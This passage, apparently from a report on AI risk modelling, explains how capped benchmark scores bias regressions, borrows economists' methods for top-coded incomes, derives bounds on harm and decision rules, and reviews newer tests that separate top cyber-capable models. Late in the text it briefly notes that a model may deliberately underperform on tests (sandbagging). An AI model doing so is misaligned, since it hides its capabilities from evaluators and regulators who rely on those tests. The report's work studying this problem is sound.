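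Rigobon and Stoker (2003), in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias*, proved that this happens whenever the true relationship is a straight line and some but not all of the predictor's values are beyond the limit. In large samples,

estimated slope = true slope × (1 + Λ)

Λ = Cov(excess, recorded value) / Var(recorded value)

The excess is the amount by which the true value exceeds the ceiling, or zero if it does not. The regression omits the excess, so the slope on the recorded value includes its effect. Only cases with the highest recorded value can have an excess, so the excess and the recorded value are always positively correlated and Λ is always positive. In the example, the excesses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so Λ is 7.5/17.5, or 0.43, and the slope is 0.1 × 1.43 = 0.143.

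The size of the error depends on the share of cases that are capped. In Rigobon and Stoker's simulations with a bell-shaped predictor, the slope was 14.5% too high when 20% of the values were capped, 32.2% too high at 40%, and 65.9% too high at 60%. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. Hoch and Austin (2003) also make this point in *Curse of the hockey stick*.

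Other defects in real benchmarks make the slope too shallow. Random measurement error in the score does this, and Rigobon and Stoker note that it can cancel out the bias from capping. *Bias From Censored Regressors* (Rigobon and Stoker, 2009) shows that least squares also gives too shallow a slope when the capping is unrelated to the true value. Leaked answers can have this effect. Suppose a ninth model has a capability of 1 and a harm probability of 0.1 but scores 5 because it has memorised the solutions. The slope then falls from 0.143 to 0.112. An analyst who knows only that a benchmark is capped and contaminated can't tell whether the slope is too steep or too shallow.

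### False effects of other variables

Analysts often add other predictors, such as a model's release date, but this can produce a worse error when the score is capped. In the invented data, harm is exactly 0.1 times the quarter, so regressing harm on both recorded capability and quarter gives a coefficient of 0 for recorded capability and 0.1 for quarter. The quarter contributes only because it carries the information about capability that the ceiling removed from the score, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that capability doesn't matter and that harm rises with time for some other reason.

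Rigobon and Stoker found a milder form of this in simulations. When a second predictor had a correlation of 0.9 with the capped one and 40% of the values were capped, the capped predictor's coefficient was 21% too low and the other's was 15% too high. Austin and Brunner simulated testing a variable that had no effect while controlling for a capped variable. In large samples, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one almost every time.

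Many properties of AI models are correlated with capability, including training compute, price and release date. If someone reports that expensive models are more dangerous than cheap ones with the same benchmark score, and many of those scores are perfect, the expensive models may be more dangerous only because they are more capable.

### Dropping the capped models

When the capped score is the predictor, the analyst can get the right slope, 0.1, by dropping the four models recorded at 5 and fitting a line to the other four. This works even if harm has random scatter, because the cut depends on capability and the models below it are as likely to be above the harm line as below it. When the capped score was the outcome, the cut removed the models that had done better than the trend.

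*Linear regression model with a randomly censored predictor* (2017) reports that dropping incomplete cases is the most common approach to a related problem, in which the limit varies from case to case. Rigobon and Stoker recommend always doing it, at least for comparison. But it removes every model at or above the ceiling, and those are the models the risk analyst is asking about. Extending the fitted line to a capability of 8 gives the correct 0.8 only because the invented data follow a straight line throughout. If harm levelled off at 0.5 above the ceiling, or jumped to 0.9, the data for the four remaining models would be the same.

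Some analysts keep the models with capped scores and add a marker variable (1 for capped models, 0 for the rest). Rigobon and Stoker (2007), in *Estimation with Censored Regressors*, showed that this doesn't correct the bias or improve the estimate. With one predictor, the marker fits the capped models' average harm, so only the other models determine the slope, just as if the analyst had dropped the capped ones. With several predictors, the marker adds the same amount for every capped model, although the ability that the capped score doesn't measure may be greater in some models, such as the more recent ones.

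They also showed that capped cases generally provide no information about the slope unless the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution. A top-scoring model with a harm probability of 0.7 is consistent with a slope of 0.1 if its capability is 7, and with a slope of 0.05 if its capability is 14. To learn about the slope from this model, the analyst has to assume how far above the ceiling such models tend to be.

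### How economists fill in capped incomes

Economists face the same question about top-coded incomes, which are recorded as a fixed limit whenever they exceed it. To measure total earnings or inequality, economists have to replace the limit with a more realistic value. The simplest method multiplies the limit by a fixed number such as 1.5, so with a limit of $150,000, every capped income becomes $225,000.

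A more principled method assumes that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution. Among people who earn at least c, the share who earn more than x is then

share above x = (c/x)^α

A small α means a long tail. When α is greater than 1, the average income above the limit is

mean = αc / (α − 1)

which is 2c for α = 2 and 1.5c for α = 3. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. A fixed multiple of 1.5 is therefore the same as a Pareto tail with α = 3, at least as far as the average is concerned.

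An economist can estimate α from incomes below the limit. Suppose 90 people in a survey earn at least $100,000 and 40 of them earn at least $150,000, the limit. Then

α = ln(90/40) / ln(150,000/100,000) = 2

and the estimated average above the limit is $300,000. If 35 people had reached the limit instead of 40, α would be 2.33 and the average about $263,000. The estimate relies on the distribution having the same shape above the limit as just below it.

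Giving every capped person the average preserves the total but removes the differences between the rich. Multiple imputation keeps them. For each capped person, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and fills in c × u^(−1/α). With a limit of $150,000 and α = 2, a draw of 0.64 becomes $187,500, a draw of 0.25 becomes $300,000 and a draw of 0.04 becomes $750,000. The economist repeats this to produce m completed data sets, runs the analysis on each, and averages the results. The uncertainty of the average combines the usual sampling variance W within each data set with the variance B between them:

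total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

This covers uncertainty about individual incomes for a given α. To include uncertainty about α, the computer also has to draw a new α for each data set. The formula can't account for the possibility that the tail isn't Pareto.

Where better records exist, analysts can use group means instead of assuming a shape for the distribution above the cap. The US Census Bureau keeps internal files with higher limits than the public ones, and researchers with access to them have calculated the average earnings of people whose earnings are capped in the public files. Users of the public data can then replace each capped value with the average for that person's group.

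### The same methods on the invented AI models

The table shows how much the slope of harm on capability in the invented data changes with the single value an analyst assigns to all four top-scoring models.

| Capability assigned to the four top models | Slope |
|---|---|
| 5 (the ceiling) | 0.143 |
| 6.5 (their true average) | 0.100 |
| 7.5 (1.5 × the ceiling, as for α = 3) | 0.082 |
| 10 (2 × the ceiling, as for α = 2) | 0.055 |

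Replacing the censored scores with their true average, 6.5, gives the correct slope, but the ceiling hides that average from the analyst. The two multiples borrowed from income research overcorrect, and the second gives a slope only about half as steep as the true one. *Linear regression model with a randomly censored predictor* warns that replacing censored values with a fixed number often leads to severe bias.

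Multiple imputation of a predictor can bias the slope if the draws ignore the outcome, which here is harm. Suppose the analyst knows that the four capabilities are 5, 6, 7 and 8 but assigns them to the models at random. The average slope is then 0.088 instead of 0.1, because the most harmful model is as likely to receive a 5 as an 8. The draws have to take each model's harm into account, so that more harmful models tend to receive higher capabilities. This requires an assumption about how harm depends on capability above the ceiling.

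### A check against other income records

The public files of the March Current Population Survey, an annual US household survey, cap earnings inconsistently, so a change in the cap can look like a change in earnings. In *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings*, Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore (2014) fitted Pareto tails to the Census Bureau's internal files and used the results to create a new series of group means for the public data. They found that earlier ways of filling in the capped values had systematically understated top earnings.

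Armour and colleagues also compared their results with those of economists Wojciech Kopczuk, Emmanuel Saez and Jae Song, who had measured earnings inequality from Social Security records for workers in commerce and industry. The trends since 1963 largely matched. When Armour and colleagues included all workers and extended their series to 2013, inequality was higher but had grown less.

This is good evidence that a Pareto tail can recover the trend in top earnings, though it doesn't test the value filled in for any one person. It is weaker evidence for using the method on capped data alone, because the researchers estimated the tail from files that showed more of it. Earlier methods used less of this information, and their estimates were too low.

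### Why the income methods transfer badly

A Pareto tail works with ratios, which are meaningful for income but not for capability, because the zero of the capability scale is arbitrary. In the Rasch model only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so we can add 10 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any prediction. But this shift does change the estimate from a Pareto tail. With α = 2, the average capability of models with the maximum score is twice the ceiling. If the ceiling is 5, the average is 10, which is 5 logits higher. After we add 10 to everything, the ceiling is 15 and the average is 30, which is 15 logits higher.

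The analyst could instead apply the Pareto distribution to the odds of solving a task of fixed difficulty, which rise by a factor of about 2.7 per logit. The average top model is then 1/α logits above the ceiling, here 0.5, wherever the scale's zero is set. With the same α, the three versions put the average top model 0.5, 5 or 15 logits above the ceiling, and the benchmark scores provide no basis for choosing among them.

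First solve time has a unit, since two hours is twice one hour. An analyst could define a model's capability as the longest solve time it can handle and estimate a tail in minutes. But harm may not have a simple relationship to solve time. In the 2025 pilot, the experts' average estimate was slightly lower for a two-hour task than for a 42-minute one.

There are also too few models to estimate a tail. In the income example, with 90 people above $100,000, a rough 95% range for α is 1.4 to 2.6, so the average income above the limit could be anywhere from about $250,000 to $500,000. With nine models, four of which have reached the ceiling, the range for α is 0.2 to 3.8, which includes values below 1, where the average is infinite. Even this calculation assumes the models are independent, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from the same developer and probably share many methods.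 A tail fitted to last year's models may also be out of date.

Income researchers often want the total or average of the capped quantity, but a risk analyst wants the average of h(θ), which generally differs from the probability of harm at the average capability. Suppose the four top models again have capabilities of 5, 6, 7 and 8, but the probability of harm is 0.40 below 7 and 0.90 from 7 upwards. At the average capability of 6.5, the probability of harm is 0.40, but the average probability over the four models is 0.65. The analyst therefore needs the whole tail distribution and the shape of h above the ceiling.

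The published elicitation studies avoid part of the problem because experts estimate harm for models described to them, without a regression on real scores. The problem can return through the wording of the question. Suppose experts give correct estimates of 0.1 to 0.4 for models at capabilities 1 to 4, but for the top level they average over all models that solve every task and give 0.65. An analyst who plots 0.65 at capability 5 and interpolates halfway between 4 and 5 gets 0.525, though the true value is 0.45. The estimates for strong models that still fail some tasks are then too high, for the same reason that the regression line was too steep.

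### What could serve as the uncapped records

The income studies succeeded because they used other records of the same people or of people like them. AI risk analysts would need comparable data on the same AI models or on models like them.

| In the income studies | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes below the public limit | Scores of models that failed some tasks | These are mostly older, weaker models |
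| Internal files with a higher limit | Results of the same models on a harder test | The two tests need a common scale |
| Social Security records | Trials of what people achieve with each model, or records of real attacks | Trials are expensive, and attack records arrive after the harm |

Using a harder test to estimate values above an easier test's limit requires some models that have taken both tests and failed some tasks on each. Suppose that, on suitable scales, three models have values of 2, 3 and 4 on the harder test and 3, 4.5 and 6 on the easier one. A fourth model has 8 on the harder test and reaches the easier test's limit of 10. If the ratio of 1.5 holds, its value on the easier test should be about 12 without the limit.

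Teshima and colleagues' method for clipped tables extends this reasoning to many rows and columns. They proved that it can recover the hidden entries exactly if a few common factors explain the whole table and the uncapped entries contain enough information about those factors. In a table of models and benchmarks, the second condition fails if some skill affects only capped scores. For example, if every strong model has reached the maximum score on the only cryptography benchmark, results from other fields won't show how much those models differ in cryptography, no matter how many there are.

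A harder test could serve the same purpose as the Census Bureau's internal files, but the analyst would still lack a counterpart to the Social Security records. Even with an exact measurement of θ for every model, the analyst wouldn't know how h behaves at those levels. Records of attacks would help if investigators noted which model the attackers had used and whether its safeguards were working. Investigators would also need to record failed attacks, because estimating the probability h(θ) requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

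## What can be concluded without assumptions about the hidden range

Any method that fills in values above a ceiling needs an assumption about those values, such as a Pareto tail or a straight line, and AI analysts have few records to check it against. They can instead assume only what they can defend and work out which answers remain possible. Economists call this partial identification and report the result as a range.

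Suppose researchers ask 100 companies whether hackers broke into their networks last year. Eighty answer, and 20 of those say yes. The true share is 20% if hackers broke into none of the companies that didn't answer and 40% if they broke into all of them. Without assumptions about those companies, the researchers can conclude only that the share is between 20% and 40%. They could report a single figure, 25%, by assuming that the companies that didn't answer are like the others, but companies that were hacked may be less willing to answer. Asking 10,000 companies wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them still didn't answer.

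Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one narrows the range. Stronger assumptions give more informative but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Charles Manski, the economist who started this line of research in 1989, calls the "law of decreasing credibility."

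A harmless-looking assumption about where values lie within a range can change a study's result. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (Fankhauser and Peled, 2026) reanalysed a study of whether impatience is linked to finishing high school on time. The test of impatience gave only a range for each person's discount rate. Assuming that each rate was at the midpoint of its range gave an estimated effect of −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.152 to −0.020. When the paper let each rate lie anywhere in its range, the interval ran from −0.226 to 0.020, which includes zero. Part of the widening came from the paper's more cautious statistical procedure. With the procedure held fixed, dropping the midpoint assumption made the interval about 27% wider.

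### The range for a model with a top score

Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, worked out what an analyst can conclude when a predictor is known only to lie in some interval. Besides assuming that the intervals are correct, they make two assumptions:

- Monotonicity: the average outcome never falls as the predictor rises. Here, harm never falls as capability rises.
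- Mean independence: for anyone who knows the true value, the recorded interval adds no information about the average outcome. Here, of two equally capable models, the one with a capped score is neither more nor less dangerous.

Under these assumptions, the average harm over the models in an interval is an average of h over that interval, so it lies between the values of h at the bottom and top. A model above the interval is therefore at least as harmful as that average, and a model below it is at most as harmful.

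In the invented regression data, the probability of harm rises by 0.1 per unit of capability, and the benchmark stops at 5. The model that scores 4 has a harm probability of 0.4, so each of the four models recorded at 5 must have at least 0.4. An upper limit below 1 would have to come from models known to be more capable than these four, and the benchmark can't identify any. The four models' average harm probability, 0.65, is an upper limit only for models whose true capability is 5 or lower.

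If experts have also estimated the harm from a model exactly at the ceiling, the lower limit rises to h(c). For every θ at or above c,

h(c) ≤ h(θ) ≤ 1

No analysis of the same information can narrow this range, because the harm function could stay at h(c) for every higher capability or jump to 1 just above c, and both curves fit the scores and everything the experts have established. The range also holds for the average probability of harm over any group of models above the ceiling, so the analyst doesn't need to know how capability is distributed among them.

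The c in the formula has to be a level that the score supports. In the five-task Rasch example, that level was 0.7 at 95% confidence, so the analyst should use h(0.7) as the minimum.

Molinari warns that mean independence can fail if the censoring is related to the outcome. For AI models, it fails if developers add safeguards because a model got a top score. Suppose attackers succeed 40% of the time with full access to such a model and 10% of the time without that access, and the safeguards keep out half of them. The probability of harm is then 25%, below the supposed minimum of 40%. The minimum therefore applies only to attackers with full access.

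### "At least" and "at most"

A lower bound on the risk of harm still holds if the model turns out to be stronger than the benchmark can measure, but an upper bound may not.

In the 2025 pilot, the five experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds with its malware. For a model whose hardest solved task was Frog WAF, their final estimates ranged from 38% to 75%. For a model that can solve every task on the benchmark, each estimate becomes that expert's minimum. All five experts' answers therefore imply a chance of at least 38%, and none implies an upper limit below 100%.

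Murray and colleagues give the example claim that above a certain score, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. This claim sets a lower bound on damage. Suppose their simulation for a model at that score puts 90% of the results above $1 billion. A stronger model does at least as much damage under the same assumptions about everything else, so at least 90% of its results are above $1 billion too. The claim therefore still holds when scores reach the maximum, but it becomes less informative because it is equally true of a model that would cause $1.1 billion in damage and one that would cause $50 billion.

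Murray and colleagues also want risk models to show how much mitigation is needed to stay below a risk threshold. Their example is aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A similar rule for AI might allow a release only if the expected annual damage is below $1 billion. To show that a model complies, the developer needs an upper limit on that damage.

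For a model that still fails some tasks, the experts' estimate for the next level up can serve as an upper limit. A model with a top score has no next level, so the benchmark gives only a minimum. If that minimum is above the rule's $1 billion threshold, the analyst knows that the model breaks the rule. If it is $200 million, the benchmark can't show whether the model complies, and an analyst who reports $200 million as the estimate will approve models that may exceed the threshold many times over.

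### Multiplying the risk factors

Lower limits on the factors of a risk model multiply to a lower limit on the total. Take the invented criminal groups again, and suppose that the figures with AI describe a model exactly at the ceiling:

60 groups × 6 attempts × 8% × $200,000 = $5.76 million a year

If none of the four factors falls as capability rises, every stronger model causes at least this much damage. Unlike a product of tail averages, this minimum holds even if the same models are good at every step. In the earlier two-step example, the product of the minimums is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the exact value for the weaker models and an underestimate for the stronger ones, so it is a valid minimum for both.

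If an analyst is 90% confident in each of four minimums, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 60%. To be 90% confident in the total, the analyst can either set each minimum at 97.5% confidence or simulate the total for a model at the ceiling and use the value that 90% of the results exceed.

A single factor can also fall while the total rises. A stronger model might make small companies worth attacking, which would bring in more groups but lower the average damage. With 600 groups and $50,000 per success, the total in the example is $14.4 million, although the damage per success is far below its supposed minimum of $200,000. An analyst who expects such shifts should assume only that the total rises with capability, not that every factor does.

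The chance of success can rise from 8% to at most 100%, so the total can't exceed $72 million if the other factors stay fixed. But the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success have no natural maximum, and if any one of them is unlimited, the total is too.

Murray and colleagues represent each expert's estimate of a quantity by a distribution with a lowest and a highest value, so the simulated damage always has a maximum. That maximum reflects the experts' uncertainty about the model they were asked about, and a stronger model could exceed it.

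A probability that is already high can't rise much, because its upper limit is 1. Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for attack steps with a baseline above 85%, to save the experts' time. AI can raise such a step's chance of success by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Even if an attack had five of these steps, ignoring their uplift would understate its chance of success by a factor of at most about 2.25, however capable the model is.

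### What narrows the range

An analyst who wants an upper limit below 1 must add an assumption or a measurement. One option is to assume that the probability of harm can rise only so fast with capability. If h(c) is 0.40 and this probability rises by at most 0.1 per logit, a model two logits above the ceiling has a harm probability of at most 0.60. For a model six logits above, the upper limit is 1 again, so the analyst also needs to know roughly how far above the ceiling the model is. The assumption rules out sudden jumps, such as the one some experts expected when models become able to find flaws that nobody yet knows about.

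Asher, Novosad and Rafkin (2018), in *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data*, used a similar assumption to study how death rates vary with education, which US records give only in broad groups. They limited the curve's curvature (how fast its slope changes) instead of its slope. To choose the limit, they used detailed data on death rates by income, where the curvature reached 1.6, and set the limit at about twice that. They then grouped the income data as coarsely as the education data and tried to recover the original curve. Their range contained the whole curve with a curvature limit of 3, but not with a limit of 1. The test was bound to favour the looser limit, because the 1.6 came from the same kind of income data, but it still shows that too strict a limit can fit the grouped data perfectly and exclude the true curve. AI analysts have no detailed curve of harm against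 capability from which to choose a limit.

A harder test that the model fails can provide an upper limit on its capability. A single failure gives only a loose limit, since strong models sometimes fail tasks they can usually do. In the Rasch model, at 95% confidence, one failed task shows that θ is no more than 2.9 logits above the task's difficulty, while failing ten independent tasks of equal difficulty shows that θ is at least 1.1 logits below it. If experts estimate a 0.70 probability of harm at that upper limit, the range for the probability of harm narrows from 0.40–1 to 0.40–0.70.

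Setting the upper limit requires a common scale for the two tests, a new round of expert estimates, and confidence that the failures are real. The limit can be too low if the tests reject correct answers, the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), or the testers put in too little effort.

Physical limits can cap the quantities that determine harm. Suppose a risk model covers attacks on 300 companies, each of which can suffer at most two successful attacks a year and lose at most $1 million in each. The damage can't exceed $600 million a year, however capable the AI model is, so it stays below a limit of $1 billion. With 5,000 such companies, the maximum is $10 billion, so the damage could exceed the limit. These caps apply only to the scenario as described, and attackers with a much better AI model may turn to other victims.

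### Acting on a wide range

Many people will find a range from 0.40 to 1 useless. Manski (2026) acknowledges in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers used to exact predictions react strongly to ranges. He quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who reports that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence entitles them to more. The objection has some merit here, because the range includes the possibility that a model slightly above Cybench's ceiling would make every attack succeed, which hardly anyone believes.

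Manski replies that exactness does not make a prediction more useful if it rests on assumptions nobody can defend. He calls such false precision "incredible certitude" and one variety of it "wishful extrapolation". An example would be using the estimate for Frog WAF as the best estimate for every model with a perfect score.

The range of possible values can be narrow. Among American women aged 50 to 54 with no education beyond high school, deaths rose from 459 per 100,000 in 1992 to 587 in 2015, an increase of 128. But this group shrank from the least educated 64% of women to the least educated 39%. When Asher and colleagues compared the least educated 64% in both years, they found an increase of between 29 and 38, well below 128. They could calculate this range because they knew what share of women was in each group, whereas AI analysts don't know how models are distributed above the ceiling.

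Even a wide range can guide a decision if the decision-maker adopts a rule for using it. Suppose releasing a model would bring $60 million in benefits, the harm would cost $100 million if it happened, and withholding the model would bring nothing. If the probability of harm, h, is between 0.40 and 1, the expected net value of release is 60 − 100h million dollars, which ranges from a gain of $20 million to a loss of $40 million.

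The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the option whose worst result is least bad, so the company withholds the model. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a result and the best one the company could have had if it had known h. The maximum regret is $40 million for releasing (if h is 1) and $20 million for withholding (if h is 0.40), so in an all-or-nothing choice the company again withholds. If it can give access to a share s of its customers, and benefit and harm are both proportional to s, the maximum regret in millions of dollars is the larger of 40s and 20(1 − s), which is smallest when s is one third.

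A company that relies on a single best guess for h releases the model if that guess is below 0.60. In the earlier example, it would therefore release the model if it used the tail average of 0.43, but not if it used 0.655.

| Rule | Value of h used | Share of customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | none |
| Minimax regret | 0.40 and 1 | one third |
| Best guess, early tail | 0.43 | all |
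| Best guess, later tail | 0.655 | none |

*Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) states that Bayesian, maximin and minimax-regret rules generally give different answers under partial identification.

The worst-case rule suits limits like the one in aviation, where the regulator doesn't accept more crashes in return for cheaper tickets. But the rule ignores what a company gives up by withholding a model. In the example, a company following it would withhold the model even if the benefits were $99 million. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic, and recommends minimax regret when probabilities are hard to assign beforehand.

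Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as losses, but its compromise of giving access to one third of customers assumes that harm is proportional to access. If the first third includes a criminal group that can do most of the damage, the company gets most of the harm for a third of the benefit. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the rule's recommendation can also stop depending on the data when the gaps in the evidence are severe enough. Here the top score still lowers the recommended share of customers, because without any test result h could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the rule would recommend giving access to 60%.

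A best guess uses information that the other rules leave out, such as the expert's view that h is very unlikely to be 1. It also gives an answer when damage has no upper limit, whereas the worst-case rule and minimax regret then require withholding every model with a top score, whatever its benefits, until someone supplies a limit. But the quality of a best guess depends on how accurate the underlying belief about the tail is.

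Further evidence can make the choice of rule matter less. If a harder test lowered the upper limit on h to 0.70, the company would give access to two thirds of customers under minimax regret, instead of one third. If the limit fell to 0.60, the company would at worst break even by releasing the model, so it would have no reason under any of the rules to withhold it.

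## Measurements that still separate models with top scores

A test can set an upper limit on a model's capability only if the model sometimes fails it. Several testers have run such tests on models that solve nearly everything on Cybench, and others have looked for differences in how models solve the tasks they all get right. Some of these measurements give a point estimate of capability, some give an interval, and some only raise the lower limit.

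### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, skeptics doubted that Claude Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the two models on all the public evidence Epoch could find, including about fifteen benchmarks, and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated.

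The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran both models on easier and harder tests. The figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, except for GPT-5.5's result on Cooling Tower, which Epoch AI reports.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate hacking tasks that take experts over eight hours each | 100% on all six | 100% on five |
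| The Last Ones, an attack on a company network | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

The six separate tasks hardly distinguish the models, but the two network attacks do. The early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same number as GPT-5.5, so anyone who tested only that version would have had good reason to call the two models equal.

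Epoch attributes much of Mythos Preview's advance to its results on these network attacks and three other tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and scores a point for each of 16 increasingly powerful things it does with the flaw, up to running any code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, and counts only full success. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench has 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability that Anthropic tested there, so SCONE-Bench shows that it is ahead of earlier models but not by how much.

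Scores on CyScenarioBench, which requires models to carry out complete attacks, are still well below the maximum. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of its runs. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

### One scale from many tests

To combine such results, Epoch uses a version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI explains, the index gives every model a single capability number and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Scores follow an S-shaped curve like that of the Rasch model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task and the slope added:

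expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 5, both have a slope of 1, and two models have capabilities of 5 and 7. The models score 99.3% and 99.9% on the easy benchmark, a gap that one faulty task could hide. On the hard one they score 50% and 88%. To estimate these values, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. The general index joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way.

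For hacking, the April version of Mythos Preview was an estimated 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but an error in the trend line they share would shift both models together and leave most of the gap between them.

Pooling benchmarks doesn't remove the ceiling, because a model with perfect scores on all of them would still get an infinite estimate, like the model that solved five out of five tasks. The estimate also depends on the ceiling assumed for each benchmark. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 software flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, so Epoch sets the ceiling at 65%. A model that exploits 400 of the flaws then counts as 69% of the way to the top rather than 45%. Epoch's results barely changed with any ceiling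 of 50% or more. For CyberGym, Epoch assumed a ceiling of 95% but suspects that the true ceiling is lower and that the benchmark is essentially saturated.

### Repeated runs and larger budgets

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that a model has to take over by completing 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. That version completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps therefore separates two models that had the same score on Anthropic's final run of Cybench.

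Ten runs on the range give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability on that particular network. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% at 95% confidence, and six successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the early and later versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would still get six or more about 18% of the time. The later version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the early version got stuck, which is further evidence that it is better.

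How much a model achieves also depends on how long testers let it work, which they measure in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in AISI's chart, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones keep improving steeply beyond 1 million tokens. So 6 out of 10 is probably a lower limit for an attacker with a larger budget.

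AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens on its separate hacking tasks. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how their success rate declines with task length. GPT-5.5 sometimes fails one of the six longest tasks under the limit but always solves it without the limit.

A tight token limit makes a saturated test useful again, as a measure of efficiency. Suppose model A needs 1 million tokens for a task and model B needs 4 million. With a limit of 2 million, A passes and B fails, although both can do the task. An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can make four attempts with A for every one with B. A risk model should represent this difference in the number of attempts. Raising the chance of success per attempt as well would count it twice.

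### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people doing the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time.

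If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. The method needs the failures at 16 hours to locate the downward part of the curve.

The best models of 2026 begin to fail only at about the length of METR's longest older tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55, because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains the one for Mythos Preview, so these figures alone hardly separate the two models. The Mythos Preview result is best read as another lower limit. The upper end of its interval, 55 hours, is far longer than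 most of the tasks, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR replaced its time horizon chart in November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, making the tasks four times as long gives testers about seven more months before models can finish them.

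Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, which is some evidence that estimates from before and after the change are comparable.

METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human experts achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A model can always be a little faster or cheaper, so this score can separate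 models for longer than a pass rate can. But the estimates are very uncertain, and nobody has built the same measure for hacking.

### Comparing correct solutions

Harder tests take a long time to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tests whether the old ones still contain useful information in the transcripts, the records of what each model did. The researchers used past releases to imitate saturation, so that they could check the predictions:

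1. They took seven or eight models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the capability of eight models from the next half-year.
2. They called a task saturated if the three strongest reference models solved it. They kept the remaining, harder tasks hidden and used item response theory to measure every model's true capability on them.
3. They showed an AI judge two correct solutions to the same saturated task and asked which came from the more capable model. The judge saw each pair in both orders.
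4. They compared the reference models with each other to learn how strongly the judge's preferences reflect a known gap in capability.
5. They used this relationship to estimate each new model's capability, then compared the estimate with the model's results on the hidden tasks.

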